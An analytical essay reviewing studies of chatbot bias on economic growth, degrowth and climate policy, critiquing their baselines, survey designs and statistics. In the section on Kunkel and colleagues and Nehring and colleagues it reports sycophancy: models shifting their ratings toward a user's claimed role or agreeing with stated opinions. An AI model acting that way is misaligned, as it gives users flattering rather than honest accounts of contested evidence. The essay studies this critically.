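Every answer leaves out nearly everything one could say about its subject, so a researcher needs a standard for what the answer should have included before calling an omission biased.

Sommer and von Querfurth compared the stories with the reports of the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, and found the stories generally accurate on causes, impacts and ways to cut emissions. The IPCC also stresses that climate change hurts some regions and social groups much more than others, but the stories left this out. The IPCC is a good baseline for judging that omission because people on both sides of the growth dispute accept it as an authority on impacts. The baseline for degrowth is weaker. The researchers point out only that social movements and academics discuss it, which is also true of many other ideas that a short story would leave out.

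Van der Ven judges the chatbots mainly by what he and his colleagues think the situation requires. In UBC Magazine he objects that their solutions are "drastically out of sync" with the time left to avert environmental crises. It is fair to criticise advice on these grounds, and the slow emission cuts in most rich countries give his objection some support. However, a reader who doubts that degrowth is necessary will learn from the study only that the chatbots' answers differed from the researchers' view. A reader who agrees that mild measures are too slow could still think the answers should have included a very high carbon tax, or a government programme to build hundreds of nuclear plants, rather than degrowth.

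Other baselines lead to different conclusions. Leaving out degrowth is accurate if the standard is current policy. The surveys that van den Bergh reports suggest that public opinion also gives little reason to include it.

Whether a chatbot mentions degrowth too rarely depends on the baseline it is compared with. Degrowth and agrowth together accounted for only 3% of the decoupling studies that Haberl and colleagues classified, but degrowth alone accounted for 28% of the researchers King and colleagues surveyed. A chatbot that brought up degrowth in one answer out of thirty would represent the decoupling studies fairly well and the surveyed researchers badly. The choice of baseline may also help explain why *Comparing advice on climate policy*, which compared ChatGPT's answers with those of surveyed experts, found ChatGPT less biased than the experts.

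The same difficulty affects the finding about male scientists from industrialised countries. If such scientists wrote most of the published research, a chatbot that summarised it faithfully would rely mostly on them too. It would pass on a bias in science, which may well be worth correcting, without adding one of its own. CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise* is open to a similar question about what the right mix of sources would be.

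### Whether a neutral question should produce degrowth

For most of the nine problems, a chatbot probably shouldn't propose degrowth when asked a general question about solutions. Air pollution and declining fisheries have specific remedies, which for fisheries include catch limits and protected areas. A chatbot that answered every question about plastic waste or soil erosion by proposing to restructure the economy would be less useful, and it would also be taking a side.

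The case for including degrowth is stronger for climate change, because the faster GDP grows, the faster carbon intensity has to fall. Even here, degrowth is different from lower demand. The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions has a chapter on demand, which covers topics such as diet, travel and the design of cities. An answer that lists only cleaner technology leaves out something mainstream researchers take seriously. It seems reasonable to expect a general answer on climate change to mention using less energy and fewer materials. The answer should also name degrowth when the user asks whether the usual measures will be enough, or whether the economic system has to change.

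A coding scheme that looks only for radical proposals would treat an answer recommending less flying and smaller cars the same as one recommending only solar panels. Researchers could defend a charge of bias more easily if they counted proposals to consume less separately and applied the same scheme to encyclopaedia articles and school textbooks on the same problems.

Still, the omission arguably matters even if each answer is defensible by itself. A chatbot usually lists a handful of leading solutions. If degrowth always ranks eighth and the list always stops at six, it will be missing from every answer, even though a substantial minority of researchers support it. Someone who asks a chatbot thirty times may never come across the idea, though they probably would if they read thirty articles by different authors. ChatGPT's 14 nearly identical stories suggest how uniform such output can be.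 Van der Ven's team also worried that a single text box with an authoritative tone leads people to take an answer as neutral fact.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all four models in van der Ven's study and the model that wrote the stories. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of research in this field, warns that frequent updates and unclear version numbers make results hard to generalise. Studies also differ in their prompts, in whether they use the public app or a direct connection to the model, and in settings such as temperature, which controls how much the wording varies between answers. Researchers often don't report these details.

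*A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability* cites van der Ven's study when it states, in the present tense, that chatbots favour incremental solutions and avoid systemic change. The study's chatbot answers date from 2023, so they can't establish whether this is still true.

The closest thing to a repeat of van der Ven's study on newer models is informal. In 2025, the climate-action group Earth Hero questioned several chatbots for *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?* All of them gave similar solutions, including renewable energy, energy efficiency, electric transport and carbon capture. Earth Hero calls van der Ven's study far more rigorous, so this is only weak evidence that the pattern has lasted. Its main complaint was that none of the answers directly addressed the near-halving of emissions by 2030 that a 1.5°C limit would require. This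 omission is easier to demonstrate than the omission of degrowth, because anyone who accepts the temperature target can check the arithmetic.

Training data might make the pattern last. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) notes a concern that models trained mainly on historical data reproduce established views and under-represent transformative ones. An experiment described in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) also found that 11 models tended to favour existing arrangements over new ones, though it did not test whether they bring up degrowth unprompted. A model that never mentions limits to growth could still agree with a survey statement that such limits exist.

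## ChatGPT compared with climate-policy scholars and judged by economists

Researchers can test whether ChatGPT favours a particular view of growth by asking it and a group of experts the same questions, or by asking experts which way its answers lean. With either method, the researchers don't have to decide by themselves what a good answer contains, but they still have to choose the experts, and that choice can change the result.

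### Three statements about growth

Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024), in *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT a survey that almost 800 climate-policy researchers had already answered. They asked GPT-4 the questions one after another in a single session between 1 and 4 December 2023. King and colleagues took their figures on support for green growth, agrowth and degrowth from the same survey.

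The eighth question asked ChatGPT to rate, from 1 to 7, how far it agreed with the three statements about growth that King and colleagues used to sort researchers into groups. ChatGPT gave no ratings, replying that as an artificial intelligence it had no opinions and could neither agree nor disagree. It then analyzed each statement under the label "Prevailing View".

| Statement | What ChatGPT wrote first | What it added | How Salekpay and colleagues read the answer |
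|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth is essential for improving life satisfaction | Traditional economics links higher GDP to better living standards | Critics think the link weakens beyond a certain point | Green growth |
| Rich countries may have to give up growth so that all poor people can reach a fair standard of living | Growth in rich countries could make it harder for poor countries to meet basic needs | Some people want growth shared more fairly, and others want to rethink what progress means | Degrowth |
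| Growth is necessary to finance environmental protection | Wealth pays for research and clean technology | Some environmentalists and economists think that relying on growth can harm the environment | Close to agrowth |

Salekpay and colleagues comment that one could even call these views inconsistent. In their conclusion, they instead describe the same ChatGPT answers as expressing no preference among the three positions.

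The wording of the statements probably explains most of the pattern. Each time, ChatGPT began with the case for the statement and then turned to other views. Two of the statements favour growth and one opposes it, so ChatGPT opened with a case for growth twice and a case against it once. Its answers on life satisfaction and environmental protection have the same structure, so it is hard to see why one should count as green growth and the other as agrowth. Reversing the statements would have tested this explanation. If ChatGPT had opened with the case for growth when asked whether rich countries can keep growing without holding back poor ones, the apparent support for degrowth would have come from the wording of the question.

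"Balanced" describes the content fairly, since every answer includes more than one view. The label "Prevailing View" is harder to defend. Few governments think rich countries may have to give up growth, and only 28% of the surveyed researchers fell into the degrowth group, though more may have agreed with this statement. Someone who saw only that answer could easily conclude that most experts want rich countries to stop growing.

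ChatGPT did give numbers earlier in the survey. When asked in almost the same words whether it agreed or disagreed with ten statements about carbon pricing, it rated all ten. For example, it strongly agreed that raising public revenue is a unique advantage of carbon pricing. Perhaps it treated growth as more a matter of opinion, but the order of the questions may also have mattered. Just before the statements on growth, ChatGPT was asked how worried it was about climate change, and it answered that an AI has no feelings. A model's answers depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so that answer may have led it to refuse the growth question too. Asking each question in a new conversation would have ruled this out.

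### How the researchers were classified

The three answers can't each stand for a position, because King and colleagues classified people by their answers to all three statements together. They used latent class analysis, a method that assumes the respondents belong to a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. A computer estimates the patterns and the sizes of the groups from the data. In the standard version of the method, the probability that a person belongs to a group is proportional to:

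size of the group × probability of answer 1 × probability of answer 2 × probability of answer 3

The three probabilities are the chances that a typical member of the group would give the answers this person gave. King and colleagues tried one to nine groups and found that three worked best. Two groups took opposite views on all three statements, and the researchers interpreted these as green growth and degrowth. They interpreted the third group, which was in between on all three statements, as agrowth.

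If someone had scored each of ChatGPT's answers as a 4, the middle of the scale, ChatGPT would probably have joined 45% of the researchers in the agrowth group, even though it had just said it had no opinion. The human figures may have the same problem. A researcher might choose 4 because they think GDP is the wrong thing to care about, which is the agrowth position, but also because the evidence is mixed or the question seems too vague to answer. The method can't distinguish these reasons. It also tends to put borderline cases in the largest group, because group size is part of the calculation. The 45% is therefore better evidence that many researchers hold moderate views than that they have adopted van den Bergh's position.

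Salekpay and colleagues write that a majority of the experts opted for agrowth. In fact agrowth was the largest group but not a majority.

### Why the expert baseline depends on the sample

King and colleagues found their respondents by searching a large index of academic journals for articles published between January 2016 and June 2021 whose titles contained phrases such as "carbon tax", "cap-and-trade" or "climate policy". They wrote to all 15,070 email addresses they found. This is a sensible way to reach people who study climate policy, but it leaves out most economists who study growth and most ecologists.

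The mix of disciplines affects the result. Economists, who were relatively favourable to green growth, made up 226 of the 764 people King and colleagues classified. About 85% of the other social scientists were sceptical of it. King and colleagues grouped the 27 ecological economists with the other social scientists because ecological and environmental economists differ so much in their assumptions and methods. A survey of economics departments would probably have found much more support for green growth than 27%, and a survey of sociologists or political scientists much less.

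Nationality matters at least as much. About 46% of the respondents came from the European Union, and only 14% of those supported green growth. Only 26% came from outside the OECD, and more than half of those supported it. If three-quarters had come from outside the OECD, which is closer to the non-OECD share of the world's population, and support within each group had stayed the same, green growth would have had at least 42% support instead of 27%.

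Researchers from richer countries tended to lean less towards green growth and more towards degrowth. King and colleagues suggest that experts may start to prioritise the environment over growth as their countries get richer. That is plausible, but they surveyed people only once, so they could not observe views changing. GDP per person explained only about 8% of the variation in positions, and American researchers were more favourable to green growth than Europeans even though the US is richer. Differences between academic traditions could explain some of the pattern.

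An assistant that matched the 27/28/45 split would therefore reproduce the views of a largely European group of climate-policy specialists. Its answers might suit a student in Germany who asks what climate-policy researchers think, but they would be a poor guide for a student in India who wants to know what economists there think about growth.

### What ChatGPT assumed about growth in its other answers

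Some of ChatGPT's other answers in the same session reveal more about its defaults, because the questions did not mention growth. Asked which gaps in knowledge about carbon pricing deserved research, ChatGPT listed ten. The first was how to set prices that "balance economic growth with significant emissions reductions". ChatGPT thus treated growth as something climate policy has to protect, as a supporter of green growth would. A supporter of agrowth would have asked which price cuts emissions enough without reducing welfare too much.

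Salekpay and colleagues also asked ChatGPT which other instruments were essential to climate policy. It named public investment in clean infrastructure, green public procurement, voluntary agreements and international climate agreements. None of these is mainly a way to produce or consume less, which fits the pattern that van der Ven's team described. But this is weak evidence, because the survey had listed no policy aimed mainly at lower consumption. ChatGPT had already answered a long series of questions about carbon taxes, subsidies and technical standards, so it would naturally suggest more of the same kind.

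ChatGPT's ratings match van der Ven's findings less closely. The chatbots in his study, which included GPT-4, often recommended public awareness and education. But when Salekpay and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the importance of six instruments, it rated information provision lowest, at 2 out of 5. The surveyed researchers gave it 3.7 on average. It seems a model can readily suggest a measure when asked for solutions and still rate it as unimportant when asked to compare it with others. A study that uses only one kind of question could miss this.

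ChatGPT's ratings don't reveal a position on growth either. In the survey by King and colleagues, degrowth supporters, compared with green growth supporters, had about twice the odds of giving direct regulation a higher rating, about a third the odds for cap-and-trade (a system of tradable emission permits), and about half the odds for innovation support. ChatGPT rated direct regulation and innovation support 4 and cap-and-trade 3. Its lower rating for cap-and-trade looks more like a degrowth supporter's, while its higher rating for innovation support looks more like a green growth supporter's.

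### Whether ChatGPT was less biased than the experts

Salekpay and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT answered with less bias than the experts, partly because it seemed to them to give all information equal weight. For example, ChatGPT and the experts rated the importance of four criteria for judging a climate policy: how well it cuts emissions, how cheaply it does so, how fair it is, and whether it can win political support. ChatGPT rated all four as extremely important, but only 52 of the experts (6.5%) did the same. Most experts gave more weight to some criteria than to others, usually to cutting emissions.

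By rating everything as extremely important, ChatGPT avoided the choice that makes the question useful, since policies that do well on one criterion often do badly on another. Its ratings therefore don't show that it is unbiased. Salekpay and colleagues partly agree, and describe some of ChatGPT's answers as politically correct. When the team asked about criteria again later in the session, ChatGPT lowered its rating for political feasibility from 5 to 4. Telling it to answer as an expert in climate policy, as a colleague suggested, also changed some answers slightly.

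On several questions where ChatGPT and the experts disagreed, Salekpay and colleagues sided with ChatGPT. For example, ChatGPT rated cap-and-trade highly effective, while the experts rated it moderately effective. The team thought that experience with such systems supported ChatGPT's rating. They may well be right, but in these cases "less biased" means closer to the team's own reading of the evidence, and van den Bergh has long argued for carbon pricing. An equally competent team of degrowth researchers might have judged the same ChatGPT answers more biased than the experts'.

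### Brazilian economists as judges

In *Ortho-Heterodox Biases and the Economist Algorithms of ChatGPT*, Iazdi (2023) asked Brazilian economists whether ChatGPT's policy advice was orthodox or heterodox, to test whether the economists' own views affected their judgments. Orthodox here roughly means the neoclassical mainstream, and heterodox means the schools that reject it, such as Marxist and post-Keynesian economics. Iazdi expected ChatGPT to lean towards orthodoxy because mainstream economics probably makes up more of its training data.

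In April 2023 Iazdi sent a questionnaire to graduate programmes in economics across Brazil. The 83 professors and graduate students who remained after exclusions read five texts without being told who had written them, and rated each from 0 (extremely orthodox) to 10 (extremely heterodox), with 5 meaning neither. Two of the texts combined public statements, one by the former economy minister Paulo Guedes and one by the finance minister Fernando Haddad. Iazdi used these to check that the judges understood the scale in roughly the same way. Guedes's text averaged 1.2 and Haddad's 6.4, so most of the judges could tell a clearly orthodox text from one that was not.

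The other three texts came from ChatGPT. The judges gave its text on interest rates an average score of 3.6, the one on income tax 4.9, and the one on reducing inequality 5.7. The overall average was 4.8. Iazdi therefore rejected the hypothesis that ChatGPT had an orthodox bias and concluded that it showed a good degree of impartiality.

The average hides the difference between the texts. An orthodox text and a heterodox one can average out as neutral, but a user who asks only about interest rates still gets the orthodox one. In that text, ChatGPT made no recommendation. It wrote that the central bank can cut rates when the economy slows and raise them when inflation increases, and that the right decision depends on the circumstances. On average, the judges still rated the text as orthodox. One possible reason is that it accepted the central bank's usual account of what interest rates are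 for, while Haddad questioned why Brazil's rates were so high in the first place. If so, a text can favor an economic framework without recommending a policy.

To test whether the judges' own views mattered, Iazdi used the 67 who had rated Haddad at least three points more heterodox than Guedes. Each had also placed themselves on the scale. The line that best fitted their ratings was:

average rating of ChatGPT's texts = 3.83 + 0.17 × judge's own position

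According to this formula, a completely orthodox judge would rate the texts 3.8, or mildly orthodox, and a completely heterodox judge would rate them 5.5, or mildly heterodox. So judges tended to think ChatGPT's advice leaned toward their own school. This is a little surprising, because studies of news coverage often find that committed partisans think a neutral report is biased against them. Judges who had placed themselves at the extreme of 10 showed a hint of this effect. Their ratings were about one point lower than the trend for the other judges would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

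The relationship was also weak, with the judges' own positions explaining about 9% of the variation in their ratings. It was statistically significant (p = 0.014), but one of Iazdi's two checks suggests that the ratings were more scattered at some points on the scale than at others, which makes the p-value less reliable.

Most of the judges described themselves as heterodox, typically choosing 8, 9 or 10 on the scale, but the formula suggests that a more balanced panel would have reached a similar verdict. The average rating among the 67 was 5.0, and the formula predicts 4.7 for a panel whose members averaged 5 on that scale. The estimate is rough because there were so few orthodox judges.

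The scale itself is a bigger problem for applying the study to growth, because a single line from orthodox to heterodox could not distinguish agrowth from degrowth. The texts also weren't about the environment or limits to growth. Some of the judges explained what they understood by "orthodox" and "heterodox", and their definitions varied. Several contrasted neoclassical economics with everything else, while others contrasted free markets with government intervention. Some thought that orthodox economists equate growth with development and heterodox economists do not, which is close to the dispute over GDP. But one pointed out that the scale works poorly in ecological and environmental economics, where both orthodox and heterodox economists may use neoclassical theory.

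### How names affect economists' judgement

Iazdi was right to hide who had written the texts. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with the same 15 statements on subjects such as globalisation, fairness and economic methods. They randomly attributed the statements to a mainstream economist, to a less mainstream or non-mainstream author, or to no one.

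Replacing the mainstream name attached to a statement with a less mainstream one lowered economists' agreement by 22% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary. Removing the name lowered agreement by 35% of a standard deviation. In a questionnaire afterwards, 82% of the economists said people should judge a statement only by its content.

*Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 2,735 economics students in ten countries, surveyed in 2017 and 2018. Switching to a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.185 points on a five-point scale, about as much as if one student in five had moved down a step, for example from "agree" to "neutral". The effect was more than twice as large among PhD students as among undergraduates and master's students, although PhD students were the most likely to say that only content should count.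 The experiment can't show whether longer training strengthens the preference for mainstream names or whether students who don't share that preference are less likely to start a PhD.

In one of the statements, the economist Dani Rodrik argued that the profession pushes economists to think alike. About 75% of the students agreed with it. But they agreed less when the researchers attributed it to Anwar Shaikh, a prominent heterodox economist.

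Javdani and Chang interpret the results as ideological bias combined with deference to authority. The results fit deference at least as well as they fit bias. In both experiments, people agreed more with a statement under a less mainstream name than with the same statement under no name, so even a heterodox author's name seems to have increased agreement. However, the students who saw no names were told that the researchers had left them out so that the statements would be judged on content alone, which may have made these students more critical.

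Trusting a name can also be reasonable, since someone who knows little about a subject has good reason to give weight to an author with a strong record. Javdani and Chang (2019) tested this explanation in an earlier version of *Who Said or What Said?* and found no support for it. If the economists had been using names as information, names should have affected experts in the subject less than non-experts, but the effect was similar for both. Changing the names also didn't affect how confident the economists were in their answers, and how much it changed the answers themselves depended on their politics. This is fairly good evidence of bias, but it isn't conclusive, because economists with different politics could also sincerely disagree about which authors are reliable.

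The experiments measured agreement with statements by human authors, not how people judge AI answers, but they do suggest precautions for using economists to test a model for bias. Judges should not know which model wrote an answer, and they should see versions without the names of famous economists. Researchers should also report each school's ratings separately. If green growth and degrowth supporters each rate an answer as biased towards the other side, the average will look neutral.

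A similar effect could enter a model during post-training. If economists with doctorates compare its answers, they might rate an argument for limits to growth higher when it is attributed to a Nobel laureate than to a little-known ecological economist. The model would then learn whom to cite as well as what to argue.

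## Thirty-one models answer a German survey on limits to growth

When Salekpay and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate three statements about growth, it declined and described both sides. Stefanie Kunkel and colleagues got ratings from 31 models by telling them to reply with only a number. Their paper, *Greener Than Humans?*, compares these ratings with the answers 2,552 people gave to the same statements in a German survey, and finds that many models express greener attitudes than the average respondent. Some of the statements are about limits to growth, but the paper reports scores that mix growth with other subjects, so it gives less direct evidence that models believe in such limits than separate scores would.

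### What the survey asks about growth

Germany's environment ministry and its environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, have commissioned the survey every two years since 1996. Seven of its statements measure "affect", meaning emotional reactions such as worry about the environment future generations will inherit. Ten measure "cognition", meaning how people think about environmental issues, not how much they know. Respondents choose one of four options from full agreement to full disagreement, or "don't know". The survey team converts the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is greenest.

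Four of the ten cognition statements concern growth or the economic system as a whole. The percentages below come from *Umweltbewusstsein 2024* (Frick, Fülling and colleagues, 2025) and include people who agreed fully or mostly.

| Statement (shortened) | Germans who agreed | Who could give the greener answer |
|---|---|---|
| The industrialised world has long since reached natural limits to growth | 69% | Supporters of degrowth or a steady state, and anyone who thinks the limits apply to resource use but not to GDP |
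| We must find ways to live well independently of growth | 85% | Supporters of agrowth and degrowth, and anyone worried that growth may stall |
| We need more growth, even if it harms the environment | 28% | Supporters of every position, including green growth |
| Only a fundamental reorganisation of the economy and our way of life can solve environmental problems | 70% | Supporters of degrowth, and anyone who considers replacing all fossil fuels a fundamental reorganisation |

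None of these statements separates the positions cleanly. A supporter of green growth would reject the third, for example, since the point of green growth is to avoid the harm. Agreeing with such a statement also commits a person to little. In the same German survey, 92% called economic development very or fairly important, so at least three-quarters of respondents must have endorsed both economic development and living well independently of growth. These figures therefore can't show whether Germans support degrowth, and models' answers to the same statements can't show whether the models do.

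### How the models scored

Kunkel and colleagues tested 31 models from the US, China, Germany and France, of which 17 were proprietary and 14 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. They excluded eight others, five because they failed simple factual questions and three because their answers depended on the order of the options. The researchers instructed each model, in German, to judge each statement by the best information available to it, always choose the most fitting option, and give no explanation. They set the temperature to 0 so that each model always gave its most probable answer.

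Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average for 2024 on both affect and cognition. Four scored below it on both, and eight scored above it on one and below it on the other. All the models' scores were between 6 and 10. Three Claude models and GPT-4.1 scored particularly high on cognition but rather low on affect, and both Grok models were among the six lowest. Otherwise, the researchers found no clear effect of a model's size, country of origin or release year.

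Twenty-two of the models were within one standard deviation of the German average, well inside the normal range of human opinion, so a model can be greener than the average German without being extreme. Kunkel and colleagues say that this range covers 68% of the population, which is the usual figure for a single score. An ellipse drawn one standard deviation wide for two scores would hold roughly 40–50% of people. The count of 19 also depends on which models the team included, since several are variants of one another, and it weights a little-used model the same as one with hundreds of millions of users.

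The models' answers were less green when the question was about money. Most gave between €50 and €200 as the price emitters should pay for a tonne of CO2, while the Umweltbundesamt estimates the damage at €300. Eleven gave about €100 or less, close to the price of a permit in the EU's carbon market, which averaged €73 in 2025. Most models also put the economic cost of a tonne at least as high as the price they recommended, whereas textbook economics would set the two equal. The researchers are cautious about these answers because models handle large numbers badly. Whether a question about preserving ecosystems mentioned billions or trillions could change the implied value by orders of magnitude. Still, willingness to pay correlated only weakly with the other scores, so a model's agreement with green statements is a poor guide to the carbon price it will suggest.

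### What the average can hide

The paper reports only the overall cognition score, not how the models answered the four growth statements. That score also covers topics such as personal responsibility towards future generations and whether environmental protection improves health.

A model could reach a high score without accepting limits to growth. If it gave the greenest possible answer to the other six statements, worth 10 points each, and a mildly ungreen answer to the four on growth, worth 3.3 each, it would average 7.3, slightly above the German score of 7.2. It would count as greener than the average German while mostly disagreeing that the world has reached natural limits and mostly agreeing that we need more growth even if it harms the environment. A model that was fully green on growth and mildly ungreen on everything else would score 6.0. There is no particular reason to think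 that any of the 31 models answered in either of these ways, but the published averages cannot rule it out.

A habit of agreeing could also raise the scores. Seven of the ten cognition statements and five of the seven affect statements are worded so that agreement is the greener answer. A model that fully agreed with every statement would score 7.0 on cognition and 7.1 on affect, compared with German averages of 7.2 and 6.5. The researchers removed models that failed the factual test, which included statements such as "Paris is located in Spain", so the remaining models did not agree with everything. But a model with a milder tendency to agree when a statement has no clear right answer would have passed the test.

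The German baseline also has problems, and they don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. Frick and colleagues exclude two statements from the official cognition score, one about reorganising the economy and one calling environmental protection a frequent pretext for raising prices. Kunkel and colleagues describe the score as an average of all ten. If they scored the models that way, they compared a ten-statement average for the models with an eight-statement average for Germans. A rough recalculation from the published percentages reproduces the official 7.2 for eight statements and gives about 6.7 for ten, mainly because 74% of Germans agreed with the pretext statement. Using the lower figure could increase the number of models above the German average but not reduce it.

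Germans became less green on these measures between 2018 and 2024, with their average falling from 7.9 to 7.2 on cognition and from 7.2 to 6.5 on affect. Some models that look greener than Germans in 2024 may therefore be no greener than Germans in 2018, which matters because models learn from text written over many years. Part of the fall may come from a change in method. According to the Umweltbundesamt's *Zeitreihenband zur Umweltbewusstseinsstudie 2024 (Factsheet)* (2026), the survey recruited people by post for the first time in 2024, and people with high incomes or a lot of education remained over-represented even after weighting.

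To find out how the models respond to questions about growth, someone would need to analyze the four statements separately from the rest. That should be possible, since *Benchmark Dataset for Environmental Values and Sustainability Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the responses of all 31 models. Until someone does this, the study supports a claim about environmental attitudes in general, but not about growth specifically.

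### "You are the CFO" and "I am the CFO"

Kunkel and colleagues also tested how easily a prompt could change the answers of GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1. They used six roles: the chief financial officer (CFO) of a large corporation, a sustainability manager, an employee of an environmental and social justice group, an economically liberal politician, a technology start-up founder and a scientist. In one version, the prompt gave the role to the model ("You are the CFO of a large corporation"). In the other, the user claimed the role ("I am the CFO of a large corporation"). The researchers treat the second version as a test of sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards the views the user seems to hold.

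They represented each set of answers as a point on a chart, with affect on one axis and cognition on the other, and measured how far it was from the same model's answers without a role:

distance = √((change in affect)² + (change in cognition)²)

The first two columns of figures give the average distance across the six roles. For the last column, the researchers averaged the six points in each version and measured the distance between the two averages.

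| Model | "You are ..." | "I am ..." | Distance between the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

One sentence about the user's job moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores nearly twice as far as the average German's scores moved between 2018 and 2024 (about 1.0), although a population average naturally moves less than an individual does. The answers mostly shifted as expected, becoming greener when the user worked for the campaign group and less green when the user was an economically liberal politician. The CFO role had a smaller effect and often lowered both scores somewhat, but the paper gives no separate distance for it.

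Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved further when the user claimed the role than when the prompt assigned it to the model, and the other two did the opposite. Kunkel and colleagues conclude from the last column that the difference between "you are" and "I am" mattered least for GPT 5.2. But movements in opposite directions cancel out in that column's averages. If a campaigner's role moves a model up by 1.3 and a politician's moves it down by 1.3, the average position doesn't change, and it still doesn't if both movements shrink to 0.7. GPT 5.2's average movement fell by about 42% when the user claimed the role, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1, so the wording proportionally affected GPT 5.2 most.

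It is also unclear how much of this is sycophancy. Several affect statements are in the first person, such as "It worries me when I think about" the environment we leave behind. If a user says they are a CFO and then presents this statement, a model could reasonably take "me" to be the CFO and guess how a typical CFO would answer. The guess might rely on a stereotype, but the model wouldn't be trying to please anyone. In another test, the researchers gave the models first-person descriptions of five types of German, from committed environmentalists to people who think fear of climate change is exaggerated. They counted it as a success when a model's answers came close to the real group's. This means much the same behaviour counts as a fault in one test and a skill in the other. The models weren't very good at it, and missed the real groups' positions by about two points on average.

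This problem affects the cognition statements less, since most of them are about "we" or about the world. Whether industrial countries have reached natural limits to growth does not depend on who is asking. If a model rates that statement differently for a CFO than for a campaigner, without being told to answer on the user's behalf, it is giving two people different accounts of the same dispute. An assistant can still change its emphasis, telling a CFO how low growth affects company debt and a campaigner how it affects emissions, without changing its view of the evidence.

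Researchers can test sycophancy more directly by stating an opinion and looking at the reply. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) tested five older chatbots on 333 opinions adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. The chatbots answered in their own words and on average agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.6 to 6.2 across chatbots. Some of the opinions were reasonable, so agreement alone does not prove sycophancy. None of the opinions concerned growth. To test for sycophancy on that topic, researchers could tell a model in one conversation that growth must end and in another that it can go on forever, and see whether it agrees with both.

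The "default" scores in the main comparison may partly be scores for a city dweller, because the prompt that Kunkel and colleagues used for all 31 models mentioned that the user lived in a two-person household in a large German city. They checked other household sizes, but if a job title can move the answers by one or two points, an address might move them a little too.

### A steady-state advocate asks ChatGPT

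In April 2023, Cole Thompson ran a much simpler test, which he describes in *Even AI Understands Limits to Growth*. Thompson is a cybersecurity specialist who directs a chapter of CASSE, the group that campaigns for a steady-state economy. He asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether the economy can keep growing forever. Bard answered that it cannot on a finite planet, and ChatGPT's reply began with "No". Thompson had expected to hear that people would find new ways to keep growing. He concluded that AI understands that endless growth is impossible, and suggested that his fellow campaigners refer doubters to it for an "expert opinion".

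The question was neutral and revealed nothing about Thompson's views, so the exchange is not an example of sycophancy. One reader suggested repeating it on the computer of someone hostile to the cause, in case the chatbots were adjusting to the user's history. This is sensible, especially for assistants that remember earlier conversations or let users describe themselves in their settings. If a CASSE member has spent months discussing Daly with such an assistant, the same question is no longer neutral.

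The word "forever" probably influenced the answers heavily, since few things can continue forever. A question about the next fifty years would have been closer to the decisions governments face, and the answer could easily have been yes. Both chatbots also argued from the depletion of resources without distinguishing the value of output from its physical quantity. They gave something like Daly's answer and left out Romer's, which is the opposite of the bias that critics of growth usually complain about.

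ChatGPT's answer also supported a steady-state economy less than its first word suggested. It rejected endless growth as impossible, but ended by recommending sustainable development and careful use of resources as ways to ensure "long-term economic growth and prosperity". Bard's suggestions included renewable energy and a circular economy, which supporters of green growth also want, as well as less reliance on consumption. A survey that recorded only a number would have classed both chatbots as believers in limits to growth and left out these recommendations.

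Thompson attributes the answers partly to AI systems having no ego and no interest in saying what people like to hear. But a system can learn to please people without an ego. Kunkel and colleagues cite research in which people judging models' answers tended to prefer ones that matched their own views, and post-training can reinforce that preference. Thompson also assumes that AI systems give more weight to trustworthy sources than to common ones, but even if they do, the trustworthy sources disagree on this subject.

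### Why a number may not predict an answer in words

A survey statement about natural limits to growth tests whether a model accepts the idea, but not whether it would bring up the idea in response to an ordinary question such as "How can Germany cut its emissions?" In 2023, chatbots rarely brought up limits to growth when van der Ven's team asked about solutions to environmental problems, while Thompson's chatbots readily accepted them. These results are compatible, and a model could score high in the German survey whether or not it brings up limits unprompted.

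The numbers also don't show how close a decision was. At a temperature of 0, a model that slightly favours "mostly agree" over "mostly disagree" gives the same answer as one that is certain. Kunkel and colleagues repeated the questions at a temperature of 0.1 and found that the answers varied by about 5% on average. This stability doesn't show that a model has a firm view, because at 0.1 a model leaning 60 to 40 towards one of two options would still choose it about 98% of the time.

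Recording the probability of each option avoids this problem. *AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, 2025) compared models' probabilities for each answer with the spread of opinion in the countries covered by a large UN climate survey. It found no significant bias towards particular demographic groups. The models expressed a wide range of opinions, some far from the human majority. The questions and models were different from those in the German survey, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but this range is a reason not to speak of a single "AI view" of the environment.

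A bare number also doesn't show how the model interpreted the statement. The claim that the industrialised world has reached natural limits to growth could refer to GDP, material use or the climate, and an economist might agree with one version and reject another. More Germans chose "don't know" for this statement (11%) than for any of the other nine. The prompt made things worse by asking models to judge every statement by the best information available, in the same format as the test statement about Paris. That approach suits a contested fact but not a claim that we should all accept a lower standard of living, which information alone cannot settle.

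In 2024 Paul Röttger and colleagues examined the gap between the two kinds of test using the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire of political statements. Models gave substantively different answers when the prompt did not force them to pick an option. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced them and on small changes in wording, and changed again when the models could answer in their own words, as they would for a real user.

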